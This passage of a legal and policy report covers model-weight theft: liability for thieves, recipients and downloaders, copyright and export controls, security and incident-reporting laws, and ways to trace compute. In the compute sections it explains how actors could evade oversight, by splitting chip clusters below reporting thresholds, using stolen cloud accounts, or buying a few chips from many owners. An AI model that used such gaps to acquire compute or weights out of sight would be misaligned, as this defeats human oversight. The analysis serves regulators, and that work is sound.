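| Knowing recipient | Applies only if they helped with the intrusion | Applies while the weights are secret | Uncertain | Applies only if they agreed to terms |
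| Later downloader | Does not apply | Probably no longer applies | Uncertain | Applies only if they agreed to terms |

### The person who takes the file

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. A first offence carries up to five years in prison if the offender acted for profit or the information is worth more than $5,000, as any leading model would be.

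An outsider who uses a stolen password to copy weights clearly breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but an insider who copies them may not. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for an improper reason. A person exceeds authorised access only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. An engineer whose job includes reading the weights therefore probably doesn't break this law by copying them for a rival. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put a folder off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed.

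State law can go further than the federal statute. California's computer-access law, which xAI invoked against its former engineer Xuechen Li, covers people who take or copy data without permission even if they were allowed to use the computer. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may also be stricter. It requires consent for each kind of access, and copying counts as one, so an engineer who is allowed to run a model but not copy it could commit an offence by copying it. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intrusions that get past a security measure.

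Trade-secret law covers the insider more reliably. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well, since a developer can sell a model's answers without revealing its weights. A developer that left them on an open server might not meet the secrecy requirement.

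Under federal law, someone who steals a trade secret to benefit anyone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this will injure the owner, can be imprisoned for up to ten years. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of this offence. Congress widened the law in 2012, after an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs' trading code. The court reasoned that the law didn't cover the code because the bank used it internally and never meant to sell it. The amended version should also protect a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

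### The person who knowingly receives a copy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not make it a crime to receive data that someone else obtained by hacking. A buyer who ordered the break-in could face charges as a conspirator, but buying the data from a thief who offered it afterwards would not by itself make someone a conspirator. Laws against handling stolen goods also fit poorly. The court in Aleynikov's case held that code copied electronically was not "goods" under the federal stolen-property law. In 1979 an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it.

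The federal trade-secret offence covers anyone who "receives, buys, or possesses" a secret knowing it was taken without authorisation, so possessing stolen weights can already be a crime in the United States. But prosecutors must prove the same intent as they would for the thief. A firm that builds a product on stolen weights would probably have that intent, while a hobbyist who keeps the file out of curiosity might not. An activist who gives copies to friends could argue that nobody was meant to profit, and a prosecutor could reply that each friend got something valuable for free. No court appears to have ruled on either argument in a case about model weights.

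A civil suit is easier to win than a criminal case. The owner must show that the recipient knew, or had reason to know, that the weights came from someone who had obtained them improperly. A judge can then order the recipient to stop using the weights and pay damages. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses a similar test, which the UK has kept. The UK has no general crime of stealing a trade secret, but its National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain, copy or retain one without authority where a foreign power is involved.

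### The person who downloads it later

Information stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known. Whoever first posted the weights remains liable for doing so, but someone who downloads them months later is probably not acquiring a trade secret.

The nearest precedent concerns DeCSS, a program published online in 1999 that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against a man who had reposted the program, because the information in it was probably too widely known by then to be a trade secret. The court added that a brief or obscure posting doesn't necessarily end trade-secret protection. A developer that gets a link to leaked weights removed within an hour might therefore keep that protection, especially since few people could download a very large model so quickly.

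No court is known to have decided how far weights must spread before they lose trade secret protection. A file that thousands of people have downloaded from Hugging Face is no longer secret, but the status of one shared among 200 members of a private Discord channel is less clear.

Licence terms give developers only weak protection. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude that the terms can bind at most the people who deal with the company. Someone who clicks "agree" on Meta's official download page probably makes a contract. People who find the model elsewhere may never see the terms, because models are often re-uploaded with the licence changed or missing. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that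 copyright law leaves free to copy. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

Copyright would give a developer a much stronger claim against someone who downloads the weights long after they leak, because it binds people who never agreed to any terms and does not depend on the weights staying secret.

### Does anyone own a copyright in weights?

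Henderson and Lemley think that weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States, mainly because no human writes them. The Copyright Office requires a person to have "actually formed" a work's expression. It has compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automatic procedure sets the billions of values. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a set of weights is arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

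A developer's best reply is that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads weights copies them exactly, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike object code, aren't a translation of anything a person wrote.

That distinction is convincing for a model trained on whatever its developer could collect from the web, but it may be less so for a customised model. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, consider it an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes someone the author of the weights. They also think specialised training sets are more likely to qualify for protection as collections. A company that wrote its own training examples would own them, but would still have to show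 that the weights contain them.

European law gives developers a few more arguments. The EU, unlike the United States, has a separate database right, but it protects collections whose items can be retrieved individually, and weights hardly fit that description. The UK has long given copyright in computer-generated works to whoever arranged for their creation, although the government has consulted on abolishing this rule. A developer there would still have to persuade a court that weights are a literary work or something similar.

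A downloader may also face a claim from authors whose books or songs the developer used for training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if weights contain a "copy" of a protected work in the legal sense, downloading them makes another copy and infringes the author's rights, even if the model never repeats a line. Courts have disagreed about whether weights contain such copies. In November 2025 the English High Court held that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them. The risk applies to both open-weight and leaked models. Developers are also discouraged from claiming that their weights store text they own, because they deny that weights store text when authors sue them.

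### Meta's takedown notices

When LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta relied on copyright anyway. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects websites from liability for what their users post if they promptly remove material after a copyright complaint, so a company can get a file taken down without going to court. Trade-secret law has no comparable procedure, so even a company that doubts its copyright claim has a good reason to choose copyright.

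On 20 March, an agent for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. The agent said that Meta owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA, and that most of the users' copies of the repository also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the group. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns complainants that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable, but GitHub did not have to decide whether the weights were copyrightable before acting.

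The affected user filed a counter-notice saying that the material did not qualify for copyright. GitHub then restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the complainant sues, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, citing Business Insider, reports that GitHub restored the material and that Meta appears to have taken no further action. Henderson and Lemley say that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people contested its notices.

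No judge considered the claim, so the outcome doesn't show that Meta would have lost. By July Meta was giving away Llama 2, and a lawsuit over the older model could have produced a ruling that weights have no copyright. Meta may still be asserting rights of some kind. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that Meta later sent a legal notice to a small project that works with local models. The article suggests the dispute concerns Llama weights, but the claims have not been fully disclosed.

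### Export control of weights

Export law applies no matter who owns a file. It controls what people send abroad and, in the United States, what they give to foreign citizens inside the country.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, published in the Federal Register, that added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the export control list as item 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted "published" weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published ones. Exporting listed weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for most countries. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria yet.

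In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, through another rule mainly about remote access to chips, The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports. This should also remove the 4E091 entry. No one had tested whether a thief who posted a closed model's weights would count as having "published" them, which would free everyone else from the control.

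Commerce has since shown that it can control a named model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export, and no court is known to have reviewed the letters.

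The letters were addressed to Anthropic, so they would be an awkward basis for prosecuting a stranger who held a stolen copy. But American export law forbids people to store or use an item they know was exported illegally, which is closer to a ban on keeping weights than anything in computer-misuse law. With the 4E091 entry gone, however, copies of most models could be sent to most countries without a licence, so there would usually be no illegal export.

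### Senator Hawley's bill and later proposals

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 alarmed American investors. Hawley's office (2025) said the bill was meant to cut China off "from American ingenuity" and stop Americans from subsidising China's AI industry.

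The bill would ban the "importation" of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. Its definition covers anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. TechInformed (2025) concluded that individual Americans who downloaded DeepSeek R1 would risk up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and that companies would risk fines of up to $100 million. That report seems to combine two parts of the bill. The prison term comes from the export-control penalties that the bill applies to wilful importation. The $100 million fine is for companies that do AI research with Chinese organisations.

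The bill doesn't mention downloading or possession, and it doesn't define importation. A court could well decide that downloading a file from a Chinese server is importing it. That would be harder to argue if someone had copied DeepSeek's weights from an American website, or had downloaded them before the ban began. Even on the critics' reading, the bill would punish acquiring a Chinese model, but not keeping one. AGORA (2025), a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as proposed, not enacted.

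Later proposals target other conduct. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, drafted by Representative Bill Huizenga in 2026, would have the government identify organisations in China and Russia that copy American models by collecting their answers, and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Neither article describes a penalty for having a stolen file, and no bill that would create one appears to have attracted public attention.

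### Should keeping stolen weights be an offence?

The law therefore punishes taking weights much more clearly than keeping them. Perversely, the more widely a thief spreads a model, the weaker the owner's claim against everyone except the thief and the earliest recipients.

Making it an offence to possess stolen weights would discourage wealthy buyers who never touch the developer's systems but give thieves a reason to break in. Police could also seize a copy without proving who took it or that the holder meant to profit. The offence could also protect the public when the owner doesn't want to sue, since a stolen model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after it stops being a trade secret.

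Since 2015 it has been a crime in Germany, punishable by up to three years in prison, to obtain or pass on data that someone else acquired illegally. The offence requires an intention to make money or cause harm, and it exempts professional journalism. It applies only to data that is not generally accessible, so it would not cover someone who downloads weights from a public link.

Researchers have good reasons to study leaked models, such as checking a company's safety claims or finding out whether a model has memorised private records. Archivists may want to preserve a version that its maker has withdrawn. A broad offence could make both groups criminals, or force them to ask permission from the company they want to examine. American courts might also object to such a law in some cases. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded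 phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had taken no part in the recording. A journalist who kept a few files to verify a theft could make a similar argument.

A ban on possession would also be hard to enforce. Police can't tell what a hard disk holds by looking at it, so they would mostly catch people who talk about their collections online. Many holders would not know they had a leaked model, because hobbyists rename leaked models and blend them with others, as they did with NovelAI's. Some models are further removed from the original. For example, Vicuna, a chatbot discussed in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), is LLaMA trained further on conversations users had shared. A possession law would have to define how much retraining turns a stolen model into a different one.

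A narrow offence looks more workable than a general one. It could cover people who knowingly buy, sell or keep the stolen weights of a model that a public body has designated as dangerous, with exemptions for approved research and a grace period for deleting copies. For an ordinary chatbot, a civil suit against the thief and any commercial user is probably enough. The designation would also need an expiry date, because open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within months, and jailing someone for keeping a stolen model would achieve little once anyone can download a more capable one.

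## Must developers secure their weights and report a theft?

Laws in the EU and three American states now require the largest AI developers to protect their weights. The state laws require a developer to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's rules come closer to requiring a report of any serious theft, although their wording is ambiguous.

### Which developers the laws cover

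*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. An H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so reaching that total would take about 69 million chip-hours. Renting the chips for that long would cost about $235 million at the median price in August 2026.

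Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. New York exempts academic research at its universities and covers only models with some connection to the state. SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit, so it may apply to developers outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

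Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for those that don't. A well-funded startup could train a very capable model long before it earned $500 million a year.

The compute threshold also leaves out some very large models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so Mistral would have had to train it on about 320 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, many times more than developers have usually reported. The EU's AI Act, which has no revenue threshold, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, which the same model would reach at 32 trillion tokens.

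### What security they require

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". New York and Illinois use almost identical wording. "Unreleased" probably describes the weights and not the model, so the duty would cover the weights of a closed model that anyone can use through a website.

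None of the three states sets a minimum security standard. A company could comply by describing weak controls and following them. It could also weaken them later if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. No such rule applied in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its protections were meant to stop. A similar change today would probably need a published justification. Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

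Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the documents stay on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

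Under the Illinois act, the auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. An audit should therefore catch a company that promises two-person approval for access to weights but doesn't enforce it. However, the act doesn't require the auditor to attempt a theft or judge whether the promised controls would stop one. The audit also doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

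The EU's AI Act requires developers to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes in more detail how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

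A company that signs the Code must define which attackers its security should stop, including "non-state external threats", such as private thieves, and "insider threats" from its own staff. The measures against insiders include background checks and training, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The company must also tell the EU's AI Office how far its controls match international standards or guidance such as RAND's 2024 study, but the Code doesn't require a particular RAND security level.

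The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so the commitment might stop covering a closed model within half a year of its release. The exemption is riskiest for a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task, and it includes no method for comparing models with different strengths.

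### When a theft becomes a reportable incident

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A theft that has hurt nobody doesn't qualify, however dangerous the model. The laws also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover such a theft either.

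New York's legislature first passed a broader rule that listed theft and inadvertent release of weights, as well as unauthorised use of a model, according to the National Law Review. A developer would have had to report such an event if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the broader list with California's definition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

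The office that will administer the RAISE Act may still consider additional reporting requirements. It could try to use this power to require reports of thefts that cause no injury, but a developer might argue in court that the legislature had deliberately removed such thefts from the reporting requirements.

SB 53's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that causes loss of or damage to property. This affects which employees the rules protect but doesn't change what the company must report. If an employee who manages such risks had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its own security framework, the company could not lawfully punish them for telling the state's Attorney General.

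In the EU, developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Act defines these by the harm they cause to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and doesn't mention weights. But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration (unauthorised removal) of weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, writes that the company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

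Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. A developer could argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident under the Act, but it would then have to explain why the Code sets a deadline for the removal of weights separate from those for death and other harm.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
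| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Is a theft without injury reportable? | No | No | No | Probably, under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days for theft of weights |
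| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. The states' fines are too small to influence a company of that size much, though a lawsuit by an attorney general would bring bad publicity.

### Testing the laws on three events

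The three cases below illustrate the gaps. In each, nobody has been hurt by the time the developer or host discovers what happened.

| Event | State AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | Other laws that might require a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies a closed model's weights | No report | Probably a report within 5 days | Securities rules, if the developer is a listed company |
| Outsiders use a restricted model through a vendor | No report | Unclear | Data-breach laws, if they saw personal data |
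| Intruders take customers' models from a hosting company | No report | Probably no report | EU network-security law; data-breach laws, if they took personal data |

If a thief copied a model's weights and later used the model to injure someone, the developer would have to report the theft once it knew enough. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the developer may never learn that the stolen copy was involved in the injury.

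The EU's requirements are less certain to apply if the thief took an internal model, because the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. In the United States, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, or important to investors. That would cover some thefts from Meta or Google's parent company, Alphabet. But the theft of a dangerous model might not qualify if the model contributed little to the company's share price.

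**Use through a vendor.** Outsiders might use a model through a vendor without reaching its weights, much as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview. This probably falls outside the states' definition, whether or not it causes injury. New York's original wording would have covered it if there was evidence of increased risk. The EU Code requires signatories to protect their models against unauthorised access, but a few people using a contractor's login may not amount to a "serious" breach. If they used the model to seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, the developer would have two days to report it.

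When models are stolen from a host, as at Fireworks AI, the victims are mostly companies that have adapted other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business that only hosts or deploys models built by others is not a frontier developer in New York. The definitions in California and Illinois also depend on who trained the model. The host's customers are not covered either, because each would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself, and adapting a public model on 300 chips for a month takes less than 1% of that.

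Uber notified its drivers after the Fireworks breach because the intruders had taken personal data. Data-breach laws would not help a customer who lost only a model containing no personal data. But the EU's NIS2 Directive, a law on network security, requires cloud providers to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and to send a fuller notice within 72. Whether an incident is significant depends on the disruption, financial loss or other damage, so the theft of one customer's adapter might not qualify.

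### Should developers report every theft in confidence?

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that timely reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen model can be such a risk before it injures anyone. With an early report, police could look for the thief before the file spread, sites such as Hugging Face could watch for an upload, and other developers could check their systems for the same intruder. Companies have little reason to volunteer the information, as OpenAI's silence about its 2023 break-in suggests. Compulsory reports would also give governments a first estimate of how often thefts happen.

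A company's report of a theft could show other thieves how to get in, and an office that holds many such reports could attract hackers. The states have dealt with part of this problem by exempting incident reports from public-records laws. In Illinois, an initial report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, so the company could withhold technical details until it had repaired the flaw.

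The reports would still not be fully confidential. California's officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The annual public summaries will leave out companies' names, but only a handful of companies are large enough to be likely victims. If a state announced a theft, journalists would ask each of them about it.

The burden of reporting depends on what counts as a theft. Leading developers face constant attacks, so if a rule covered every attempt, or every checkpoint an employee saved in the wrong folder, the serious cases would be hard to find among the minor ones. A rule limited to confirmed or reasonably suspected removal of weights from the company's control would probably produce very few reports. Some early reports would be wrong, as Fireworks' first notice was, but all three states let developers amend them. A harder problem is that the duty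 begins when a company learns of the theft, which gives managers a reason not to investigate too closely.

Companies also complain about overlapping rules. One intrusion can already require notices to data-protection authorities, investors and customers, and each additional notice takes time during an emergency. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compares the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline to existing rules on cybersecurity breaches. But the existing notice rules protect customers and shareholders, and often wouldn't apply to a theft of weights alone. The three state laws also allow regulators to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, so a single federal report could eventually replace most of the state paperwork.

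A narrow duty therefore looks justified for models above the compute thresholds. Hosting companies should also have to tell a developer promptly when intruders may have accessed its weights, since the developer can't report a theft it doesn't know about.

### Enforcement by December 2026

There appear to be no publicly known fines or lawsuits under these laws over the protection or theft of weights. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of the Illinois duties, including the audit, start a year later. California's Attorney General has been able to sue since January 2026. The European Commission gained the power to demand information and order recalls on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview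 of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The lack of visible cases is little evidence of how well companies comply. Incident reports are confidential, and California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, followed by New York's in 2028 and Illinois' by 2029. Those summaries may omit thefts that injured nobody, because developers don't have to report them. Until the Illinois audits begin, attorneys general will rely largely on employee whistleblowers to find out whether a company follows its own security framework.

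## Could governments trace who holds large stocks of compute?

Governments could probably find most clusters of tens of thousands of AI chips. A private person with 1,000 chips would be much harder to spot, and no American rule in force in December 2026 appears to require that person to report them to the government. The United States has put most of its effort into keeping chips out of China, which has produced a lot of evidence about tracing but few rules about who holds chips inside the country.

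### Why compute leaves a trail

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, sets out the usual case for tracing compute instead of software. Chips are easier to trace because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a weight file in a few hours. Few companies make the best chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. A government could therefore get records of most new chips from a handful of firms.

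Large stocks are also expensive and use a lot of electricity. A standard machine with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need nearly 130 megawatts before cooling. Getting a connection of that size requires long talks with a power company. But 1,000 chips need only about 1.3 megawatts, roughly the average use of 1,000 American homes, and a factory can easily draw as much.

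Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. NVIDIA sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and regional partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Individual chips are harder to follow once they are inside complete servers, and owners can resell the chips. NVIDIA's records are therefore a poor guide to who has a chip after five years, though they are a good guide to who first bought it.

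### Reporting large clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies, individuals and other organisations to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The threshold applied to machines in a single data centre joined by a fast network. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring quarterly reports. No federal duty to report clusters appears to have replaced it.

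An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so reaching the threshold would have taken about 100,000 chips, which would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. A private holder of 1,000 chips would have reached only 1% of the threshold.

The line made sense for training. At 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws on frontier developers, while 1,000 would take almost eight years. But running a stolen model takes far fewer chips. At 20 agents for every eight H200s, 1,000 H200s could run about 2,500 agents at once.

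The government could lower the reporting threshold to 1,000 chips. It would then receive reports from many universities, banks and small cloud companies, nearly all of them harmless, and officials would have to pick out the few worth investigating. A buyer could still avoid reporting by putting 900 chips in each of several buildings, or by buying them through several companies.

To prevent such splitting, officials would have to know who really controls each company and add up all the compute that belongs to one owner. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a law that made them report their real owners, so a cluster rule would need its own requirement to report ownership.

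Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. A B300 performs more than twice as many operations a second as an H100, so fewer than 50,000 of them would now reach 10^20. Better software, by contrast, lets people do more with a cluster below the threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 12,500 two years later. A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but each cut would cover more ordinary users.

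### Identity checks on cloud customers

A register of chip buyers doesn't cover people who only rent chips. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, modelled on the checks banks make. A provider would verify the identity of any customer who rented enough compute to train the most advanced models, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. It could also suspend a suspicious customer's access, whereas a company can't take back a chip it has sold.

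Egan and Heim limited the checks to very large customers, which kept down the cost and protected everyone else's privacy. Because of this limit, their scheme would miss a person who rents 24 chips to run a stolen model.

The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and record details such as physical address, means of payment and IP address. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Americans would have been exempt, but providers would have had to establish which of their customers were American. Industry groups objected to the cost and the loss of privacy. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

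Congress has since considered the Remote Access Security Act, a broader measure that would let the Commerce Department's BIS require licences for using controlled chips over the internet. For nearly twenty years, BIS has not treated cloud services as exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The law firm expects cloud companies to need stricter customer verification as a result, though the bill would mainly give BIS authority to write rules. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

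BIS has used its control over chip sales to influence cloud companies. A rule it published in the Federal Register in January 2026 makes some licences to sell chips to China conditional on the buyer screening its customers' identities to keep out unauthorised remote users.

Another BIS rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for selling chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Legal 500, *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026). TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the threshold in Biden's order. BIS counts linked data centres together,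 so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between buildings.

The November rule shows that a government can set a threshold low enough to cover a small cluster. It avoids most reports of harmless activity by applying only to certain customers. Its main weakness is that it depends on what the supplier knows. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) advises suppliers to look closely for direct or indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries. American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a supplier that accepts a convincing false identity may have done nothing wrong.

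People can evade these identity checks by using stolen accounts, as they do in LLMjacking. Even when a provider knows a customer's real name, it can't tell which model the customer is running without inspecting their work, which many businesses would refuse to allow. The identity records would also attract thieves. The Fireworks AI breach exposed Uber drivers' licence numbers, and a cloud company might hold passport scans for millions of people.

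### Registers of chips and their owners

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described how inspectors could check that nobody was secretly training a very large model. Each data-centre chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare these records with the training the owner had reported. They would also need a directory of who owned each chip, so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system. Shavit left consumer devices out of the scheme.

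A directory like this would be useful even without the training records. The manufacturer would register each chip's identity and first buyer, and later owners would have to register any resale, as car owners do. Inspectors could then ask an owner to produce a random selection of their registered chips.

Random checks work well when many chips are missing. Suppose an owner has registered 1,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who asks to see 30 at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the owner has sold only 10, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to ask for nearly 260 chips to raise it to 95%. A register would therefore make it hard to move chips by the thousand, but someone who bought a few from each of many owners might still build up a useful stock.

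No government appears to keep a general register of AI chips. A register started now would miss the millions already sold, unless owners had to declare them. The administrative cost should be modest compared with the chips' price, since NVIDIA and server makers already give their products serial numbers. Visits to data centres would cost much more.

The more serious objection is that a register gives power to whoever keeps it. It would show where the most valuable machines are and who could build a competing model. A government could use it to pressure its critics or to decide whose chips to seize in a crisis, and a criminal with a copy would know which buildings to rob. A law could require a court order to look up an owner's name and have an outside body record every search. That would discourage casual misuse, but a government that controlled both the courts and the register could ignore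 it. Leaving the records with manufacturers would avoid giving the government all of them, but NVIDIA would learn even more about its customers, some of whom design rival chips.

### Checking where a chip is

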